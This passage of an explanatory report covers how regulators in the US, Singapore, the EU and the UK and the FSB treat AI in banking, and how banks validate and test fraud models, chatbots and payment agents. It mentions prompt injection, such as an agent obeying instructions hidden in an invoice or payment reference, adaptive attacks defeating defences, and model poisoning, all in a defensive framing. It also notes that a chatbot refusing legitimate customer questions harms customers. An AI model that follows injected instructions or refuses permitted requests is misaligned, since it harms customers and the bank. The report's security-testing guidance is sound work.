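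The FDIC has asked for comments on its own IT examinations, which look at how banks identify and manage technology risks. It mentions agentic AI, the most advanced models and banks' growing dependence on outside suppliers. It asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from a properly controlled experiment, and whether the current rating system is fair. The comment period runs for 45 days from formal publication, according to FedScoop. A request for comment changes nothing by itself, but the answer to the first question could matter a good deal to a bank that wants to test a payment agent with a few hundred customers before a full launch.

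### Singapore's single set of guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, both conventional and generative, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. A Singapore bank can therefore manage its fraud model, chatbot and agents under the same guidelines. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it judges how risky the firm is.

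The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from that date and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. This gives a bank time to find all its AI systems and fix the worst ones first. But a chatbot already in use may run for two years before MAS expects its bank to meet every section, so the bank should fix known security flaws without waiting for these deadlines.

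The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects firms to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. The controls include testing, cybersecurity, monitoring, human oversight, data governance and change management, and firms should review them regularly. How extensive each control must be depends on the risk, so a small payment firm with one purchased fraud model needs less than a bank with hundreds of systems. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, but a firm does not have to create an AI committee if its existing committees can do the job.

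Firms remain accountable for their suppliers' AI. If a firm cannot reduce the risk to a level its board accepts, MAS says it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. This is realistic only if the firm has prepared an alternative. A bank that runs all its customer service on one rented model cannot easily suspend that model, so it needs a fallback plan before it signs the contract.

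Guidance on agents is less complete. MAS proposed checkpoints for agents' actions in its July white paper and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what more is needed.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its sound practices for responsible AI adoption on 15 October 2026. The practices are voluntary because the FSB has no power to fine or inspect banks, but they may still have an effect through the national authorities that have those powers. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, written about the June draft, predicts that they will influence supervisors because they collect expectations that several major regulators already share.

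PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that four of the twelve practices concern how the whole firm is run, such as the role of the board, and eight cover an AI system's life from proposal to retirement. The practices include choosing technology, assessing risk and governing data. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, adds that firms should test and monitor each use in proportion to its importance and risk. They should also prefer systems they can explain where appropriate and feasible, or consider other controls to make up for a lack of explanation. A bank might, for example, accept a less explainable fraud model but have an analyst review any refusal that a customer disputes.

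The biggest changes from the draft concern AI agents. In its June draft, the FSB suggested human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In the final text, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval and says closer human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. According to InfoCom, the intensity of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of the use, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

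The broader wording is an improvement because it lets a bank set triggers for new payees and irreversible payments as well as large amounts.

The FSB also dropped the draft's idea that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison was partly useful, because an agent, like an employee, needs a defined job, a named manager and no more access than the job requires. But an agent may follow an instruction in the small print of an invoice to change the payee, which an employee would usually know to ignore. Copies of an agent also share the same flaws, while employees mostly make different mistakes. PYMNTS quotes the final report as saying that an agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank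 that approved an agent in March should therefore not assume that the approval still holds after the agent gains a payment tool in June.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the main texts are binding. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It lists assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores as high-risk uses, but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If Ruth banked in the EU and asked for a higher credit limit, the lending system that assessed her application would probably be high-risk, while the fraud model that blocked her purchase would not.

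Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must have risk management, logs, human oversight and protection against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed these duties, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The Act will require protection against such attacks for models that decide on loans but not for fraud models, which is slightly odd from a security point of view because thieves try to get past fraud models every day.

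For chatbots, the Act mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure helps Ruth decide how much to trust an answer, but it does not prevent prompt injection. An agent is not high-risk merely because it makes payments, though it could be if it also assesses whether people qualify for loans.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, fills part of the gap. It covers banks' and payment firms' information technology in general, so it applies to all three systems whether or not they count as high-risk AI. Firms have to manage technology risks, test their systems (some with simulated attacks on live services) and report major incidents to their supervisor. The first report is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A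 bank therefore needs to decide in advance whether a hijacked refund agent would count as a major incident.

DORA also sets requirements for contracts with technology suppliers. For important functions, these include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. If a bank rents a language model for a payment agent that supports an important function, it must secure the audit right, though this may be hard to negotiate with a large AI company.

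The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, several of which apply to banks. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes giving them information they can understand and support they can use. A chatbot that refuses legitimate questions or gives customers no way to reach a person could breach this duty even if nobody has attacked it. Under the senior managers regime, named executives are accountable for their areas of the business and cannot shift that responsibility to the software. Operational resilience rules require a bank to keep disruption to important services, such as payments, within a limit it has set.

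The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority adds guidance on model risk, which took effect in May 2024 and is aimed at banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes outputs that are not numbers, so it can cover a generative chatbot, which SR 26-2 excludes. An international bank could easily have to treat a chatbot as a model in London but not in New York. Applying the stricter treatment in both places is probably simplest.

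### The three systems side by side

The table covers systems that a bank runs itself. Ruth's shopping agent belongs to another company, so these texts mostly affect how her bank deals with it.

| Text | Status | Fraud model | Generative chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | US guidance | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| OCC framework | Guide for US examiners | Mostly left to SR 26-2 | Covered, including false statements about fees and rates | Covered; Tier 1 if autonomous |
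| MAS guidelines | Singapore guidance, in effect from October 2027 | Covered | Covered | Covered; consultation on further guidance in 2027 |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Covered | Covered | Covered, with triggers for human approval |
| AI Act | EU law | Not high-risk | Must be recognisable as AI | High-risk only for certain uses, such as judging credit |
| DORA | EU law | Covered | Covered | Covered |
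| UK rules | Law and guidance | Model-risk guidance at some banks | Consumer Duty | Senior managers and resilience rules |

### Principles or precise rules

The financial industry mostly prefers principles to detailed rules. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, told the FSB that the FSB's practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. The FSB had already said that its draft was not meant to create such requirements (Orrick, 2026). GFMA's members would bear the cost of detailed rules, so they have an interest in opposing them, but that does not make the argument wrong.

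Rules that require a specific chatbot defence can become outdated. If a supervisor had ordered every bank in 2024 to install a particular prompt-injection classifier, banks would have bought it and examiners would have marked them compliant. A year later, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks would probably have bypassed it. The rule would then have done more to protect banks from criticism than to protect customers from attackers. Precise rules can also block useful designs, and the EU's authentication rules are already hard to reconcile with open mandates.

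The first argument for precise rules is that they help banks with no AI specialists. A bank told to apply "appropriate" controls may not know whether a month of testing is excessive or far too little, and it may end up paying a consultant whose answer is also a guess. Vague standards also make it easier for a careless bank to argue that its controls were proportionate. The permissive wording of the OCC's framework and the narrower standard for MRAs add to this problem, because an examiner who finds a weak control has no firm rule to cite and, in many cases, no power to require a fix.

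Methods of defence change quickly, so it makes sense for a supervisor to leave those to the bank and set requirements for outcomes that hardly change. For example, a supervisor could require that a customer can never obtain another customer's records through a chatbot, and that a bank can stop every copy of its payment agent within a set number of minutes. Neither requirement would need to name a product, and an examiner could check the second by timing a shutdown.

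## How a firm shows that its controls work

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a control works, based on evidence that other people can check. An examiner can check a shutdown procedure by timing it, but a claim such as "the chatbot cannot reveal another customer's data" is harder to check because the bank has to show that something will not happen.

### Three different claims

Suppose the chatbot's tool for looking up refused payments takes the customer number from the login, so the language model cannot control whose records the tool opens. The bank might claim that this control exists, that its design would stop a particular attack, or that it worked over a particular period.

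| Claim | Evidence | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The code, its settings on the live system and a record of it running | Developers, with internal audit checking a sample |
| Its design would stop the stated attack | A precise description of the attack, a review of the code and tests that try the attack | Independent validators and outside testers |
| It worked from January to June | Complete logs for those months, a list of failures and a record of every change | The team that runs the system, with internal audit checking the records |

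Good evidence for one claim about a control can leave another unsupported. The control may be well designed, but a programmer may have switched it off for two days in March while fixing a fault. Even if the logs show that it ran every day, the bank may have since added a second tool without it.

In *AI Security in Financial Services*, Brauchler (2026) reports that testers regularly find supposedly isolated AI systems that share infrastructure with other services and have more permissions than they need. He works for NCC Group, which sells this kind of testing, and he gives no numbers. His account is still a good reason to inspect the live system as well as the design documents.

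Developers know a system best, but they usually want to launch it. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve therefore recommends "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get changes made. Standing matters because finding a leak protects nobody if the validator cannot delay the launch. Internal auditors check whether the validators' work was rigorous and whether staff followed the bank's policies, but they generally do not repeat the validation. Outside testers try new attacks, but they may have only a few weeks and usually test only what their contract covers.

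### Validating a fraud model

SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess *conceptual soundness*, validators examine the model's design, its assumptions and the choice of data. In a fraud model, they should look for features that contain information that wasn't available at the time of the purchase. Suppose one feature counts the disputes on a card, and the developers computed it from today's records. For a stolen card, the count includes the dispute about the purchase being scored. The model will look excellent in testing and do much worse in live use, when nobody has disputed the purchase yet.

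The Federal Reserve suggests comparing a model with other models when theory is not the most practical way to judge it. To test a complex fraud model, a validator could train a simple logistic regression on the same data. If the complex model catches hardly any more fraud, the bank needs another reason to keep it, such as better resistance to evasion.

*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Suppose the developers trained the model on payments from January to June and report a recall of 90%. The validators test it on payments from September, after most of the fraud reports have arrived. Of 2,000 confirmed frauds, the model flags 1,640, or 82%. With a sample of that size, chance accounts for less than two percentage points either way, so the model does perform worse on newer payments. If the bank had set 85% as the minimum, it should consider adjusting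 or rebuilding the model.

SR 26-2 lists back-testing and outlier analysis among the forms of outcomes analysis, but it does not list testing with attacks. A bank has to add attack tests itself, because models with almost the same recall can differ greatly in how well they resist evasion, as a simulation by Lunghi and colleagues showed.

*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs well as products, customers and markets change. Drift measures can show that payments have changed, but validators also need to decide whether the original tests still apply. If shopping agents place 1% of purchases when the model goes live and 10% a year later, a validation based on human shoppers no longer covers an important group. The bank should decide in advance what result would trigger a review and who would do it.

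### What carries over to a chatbot

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but a bank can still apply much of its method to a chatbot. Like the models SR 26-2 covers, a chatbot needs a clear purpose, a record of its known limits and validators who did not build it.

The validators can assess conceptual soundness only in part. They can review everything the bank built, including the login, tools, document search and standing instructions, but they usually cannot review the supplier's training data or methods.

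Outcomes analysis can compare a fraud model's predictions with fraud that is later confirmed, but no later event shows whether a chatbot explained a refusal correctly. Staff therefore have to compare a sample of the chatbot's replies with the bank's records, using ordinary code to check amounts and dates.

A fraud model that a bank built itself stays the same until the bank changes it, but a supplier can replace a rented language model overnight. If that happens, the validation report describes a model that the bank no longer uses. A bank should ask for a fixed, dated version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it.

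The bank can also send the live chatbot the same 200 test messages every day. If it normally answers 96% correctly, random variation will usually move the daily score by no more than about three percentage points, so a fall to 90% suggests that something has changed. Some of the messages should be known attacks, because ordinary questions may not reveal a change that affects only the model's resistance to attacks.

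If a validated fraud model starts to fail, the bank can retrain it or change its threshold. With a rented language model, the bank can only change the instructions, restrict the tools, or switch to another version or supplier. Controls outside the model are easier to validate. If the database blocks requests for another customer's records whichever model sends them, most of the evidence for that control is still valid after a model update.

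### The US framework and its 230 objectives

In February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which adapts NIST's general AI framework to finance. A committee of financial authorities and a council of financial firms jointly developed it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. Both groups credited the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, as a co-author, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. More than 100 financial firms and associations took part. The framework is voluntary.

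The framework contains 230 *control objectives*, each describing a policy, process or step that reduces a risk from AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) lists 81 under NIST's Govern function, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services to help firms use it.

The number of objectives that apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) gives 21 for the Initial stage, 126 for Minimal, 193 for Evolving and all 230 for Embedded. A firm finds its stage by filling in a questionnaire, starting with the most advanced stage and stopping at the first one where any of six statements describes it. A bank whose fraud model refuses payments automatically would probably count as Embedded, even if it used AI for little else.

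FTI Consulting gives the example of a bank that has a simple help-desk chatbot and provides ChatGPT to all its employees. The bank could reasonably count as either Minimal or Evolving. FTI recommends Evolving, the higher stage, which adds 67 objectives, because a bank that underestimates its use of AI may miss controls it needs. Consultants benefit from longer lists of objectives, but the reason is sound if employees are pasting customer records into ChatGPT. FTI also points out that a firm needs a basic inventory of its AI to answer the questionnaire, yet building that inventory is one of the tasks in the framework.

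A reference guide of more than 400 pages offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence in all. KPMG stresses that these are illustrations, so a bank can choose evidence that suits its own system. Two of the objectives that Braswell (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, summarises are relevant to the chatbot:

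- **Measure 2.10.1** covers examining an AI system's privacy risks, documenting the results and preparing for incidents such as data breaches. The bank could keep a dated risk review, the results of tests with invented customers, and the record of a practice breach with the time staff took to shut off the chatbot.
- **Manage 3.1.5** covers monitoring the risks from third parties, including whether they keep to their contracts. The bank could compare the supplier's change notices with its daily test results. If the results shifted sharply on 9 May and no notice arrived, it has a reason to ask whether the supplier broke the contract.

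A bank could satisfy much of the first objective with documents showing that it considered the risk, but those documents alone would not show that an attack fails. Some of the framework's references also need updating. KPMG lists SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve replaced two months after the framework came out.

### Singapore's handbook and ISO certificates

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026) published a comparable handbook in March through Project MindForge, its AI project with the financial industry. A group of 24 banks, insurers, investment firms and other partners wrote the handbook, which covers conventional AI, generative AI and agents. It is separate from the Association of Banks in Singapore's handbook on chatbot guardrails.

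Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes 17 broad recommendations, called considerations, each with practices for carrying it out. The US framework's numbered objectives and sample evidence suit a bank that wants to find gaps quickly. MindForge adds case studies in which firms describe their experience, and these may be more useful to a bank deciding how to organise the work. Both mainly set out what firms should do, so a bank could follow either closely and still have a chatbot that leaks information.

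In its draft guidelines, which the handbook supports, MAS also expected firms to document AI development well enough for an independent reviewer to understand it and perhaps reproduce the results. Results from a rented model may become impossible to reproduce once the supplier withdraws that version, so the bank should save the exact test messages, settings, tool results and replies.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers a firm's AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which it runs its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that the system meets the standard and that the firm follows it. NIST has matched the recommendations in its own framework to the ISO provisions on AI policy, objectives, development processes and suppliers. A certificate is useful evidence that a firm's AI work is organised, but the audit does not measure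 resistance to attack, and a certified firm can still run a chatbot that fails against a new prompt injection.

### Threat-led penetration testing in the EU

DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology, requires some firms to let testers attack their live systems. In these tests, called *threat-led penetration testing*, the testers base their attacks on intelligence about criminals who might target the firm. National or European authorities choose the firms, mainly systemically important banks, the largest payment firms, and important exchanges and insurers. Each chosen firm must normally complete a test at least every three years, though its authority can change the interval.

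1. **Preparation.** A small team inside the bank proposes which important services to test and hires the testers. The authority approves the scope.
2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside provider studies the bank and its likely attackers, then writes realistic scenarios.
3. **Attack.** The testers try to reach agreed targets for at least twelve weeks. The bank does not warn the staff who defend its systems.
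4. **Closure.** Testers and defenders write reports and replay the attacks together, and the bank plans its fixes. The authority then confirms that the test met the legal requirements, which is different from confirming that the bank resisted the attack.

The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions, but must use outside testers for every third test.

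The scope of the test depends on which services are important, whatever technology they use. A fraud model or payment agent is in scope if an important payment service relies on it, while a chatbot that only answers general questions might not be. Test reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often testers have attacked AI systems.

Such a test may not have covered the bank's AI. The testers may have reached their target with a stolen employee password and never touched the chatbot. Some AI attacks are also unsuitable for a live test. Poisoning a live fraud model, for example, could cause wrong decisions about real customers, so testers should try it on a copy. A chatbot can also change many times in the three years between these tests, so the bank still has to test it during that time.

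### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get another customer's data from the chatbot, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

A true success rate above about 1% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the test is good evidence against such a rate, but it cannot rule out a lower one. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes in a million similar conversations. When testers see no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so they would need about three million attempts without a success to bring the bound down to one in a million.

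The bank has to state which conversations its percentage describes, because theரate applies only to conversations similar to those it tested. If all 300 attempts were attacks and only one real conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a million real conversations contain 100 attacks, and a 1% rate would mean about one leak.

The attempts must also be independent. If a program wrote the 300 messages by rewording ten basic ideas, all versions of one idea may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test contains only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

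If one attempt succeeds, the bank has to start the count again after fixing the fault. It cannot delete that result and report 299 clean attempts, because those attempts tested the old version.

An adaptive attacker violates a more basic assumption, that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Once a revised message works, the attacker can reuse or sell it, and it may succeed almost every time. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks rarely beat Meta SecAlign, but adaptive ones nearly always did. Running thousands more fixed attacks would have given a more precise estimate of the low success rate without revealing the weakness to adaptive attacks.

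*Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a chapter of a security standard from the non-profit OWASP, therefore includes a check that testers design attacks to defeat the defences in use, and that resistance does not fall from one release to the next. A bank should report the result of such a test together with the effort behind it, for example "two testers who knew the full design found no leak in ten working days". This does not give a probability, but it lets a reader judge whether a real criminal would try harder.

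For the chatbot, the best evidence may come from code review rather than statistics. If the server adds the customer number and the database enforces it, a reviewer can inspect the code behind every tool and confirm that no message can change the number. Testing is still necessary, because the reviewer may overlook another route to the data.

### A short assurance file

A bank can put the evidence for one control in a short file. The figures in this example are invented.

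| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer logged in to the app cannot obtain another customer's account data through the chatbot. The claim does not cover a thief who has the customer's unlocked phone. |
| Threats | A customer asks for someone else's records; a payment reference contains hidden instructions; the software shows a saved answer to the wrong person; a fault fetches the wrong record. |
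| Tests | Reviewers inspected all 12 tools. The database refused 2,400 automated requests for the wrong customer's records. Two testers who knew the design found no leak in ten days. The checking program caught a leak that the testers had planted. |
| Logs | From January to June, a program compared the customer at login with the owner of the record in 4.1 million tool calls and found no unexplained mismatch. The database counted 820 more calls than the log contains. |
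| Exceptions | Joint account holders can see each other's payments. On 4 March, the chatbot showed one customer's saved answer to another. Nobody has tested the telephone version. |
| Owner | The head of digital banking, by name, with a deputy. |
| Retest triggers | A new model version, tool or data source; a change to the login or saved answers; any leak; six months since the last full test. |

The planted leak tests the test itself. If the checking program had missed it, "no leaks found" would have meant very little.

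The log comparison missed the March failure because the chatbot can show a saved answer without making a tool call, and the bank learned of the failure from a customer. The bank therefore cannot claim that the control worked for the whole six months. It needs to fix the way it saves answers, add a check that the account details in each reply match the login, and start a new period. The 820 missing log entries are only 0.02% of the calls, but the bank should investigate them too, because one fault could both lose a log entry and fetch the wrong record.

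OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends reporting untested threats as findings, so the file includes the telephone version. It also recommends combining AI attacks with ordinary application testing, which can find flaws in the server that runs the chatbot's tools.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to ask where a control is, who owns it, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. It argues that an answer from a system log is easier to defend than one from a policy binder. It says federal oversight may be less aggressive now, but expects state regulators to look to the US framework. A file like this would answer most of these questions in a page or two, with links to the full records.

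### Gaps in suppliers' evidence

A bank that rents its language model has to rely partly on the supplier's evidence. This often includes an ISO certificate, a summary of the supplier's own attack tests, and a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Neither type normally measures how often prompt injection succeeds against a customer's chatbot.

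The bank first needs to check that the evidence covers the service it uses. A certificate may apply to a different product, and a test summary may describe an older model. The supplier may also have tested the model without tools, while the bank has connected it to customer records. If the summary gives an attack success rate, the bank should ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they adapted their attacks, and how they decided that an attack had succeeded.

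The timing of assessments causes another gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* call for independent assessments at least once a year, and for auditors to check that the provider's audit policies cover automated model updates and retraining. If the provider updates the model every month, an annual report may be eleven versions out of date before the next one arrives. The bank can partly close the gap by rerunning its own tests after each update. The website myctrl.tools, which reposts NIST's advice, recommends attack exercises to find differences between a system's claimed and actual performance.

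Under SR 26-2, a bank that cannot see a supplier's code or data should still try to understand how the model works, and should monitor its results. It should also document and evaluate any changes it makes to the model for its own needs. For a chatbot, the equivalent changes are the instructions, documents and tools the bank adds, and the supplier cannot provide evidence about those. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, customers should therefore commission independent audits of their own use of AI and track each finding until they have fixed it.

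If the supplier refuses to share test details or allow testing, the bank should record that as a gap in its assurance file. It can then limit the model's access, because it needs much less evidence for a model that cannot open customer records than for one that can.

### Whether good assessments predict fewer incidents

The US framework and the MindForge handbook both date from early 2026, so nobody has yet had time to show that banks which follow them have fewer AI incidents. Even with several years of data, a simple comparison could mislead. A bank with good logs detects more incidents than a careless one, so it may look worse. Firms that volunteer for an assessment may already be more careful, which would make the assessment seem more effective than it is.

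A bank can at least compare its control ratings with its incidents. Suppose nine of last year's ten incidents involved controls the bank had rated effective. If it rates 95% of its controls effective, it would expect about nine even if the ratings were worthless. If it rates only half of them effective, a count of nine suggests that its assessments miss something important, or that staff report failures more often for the controls they trust.
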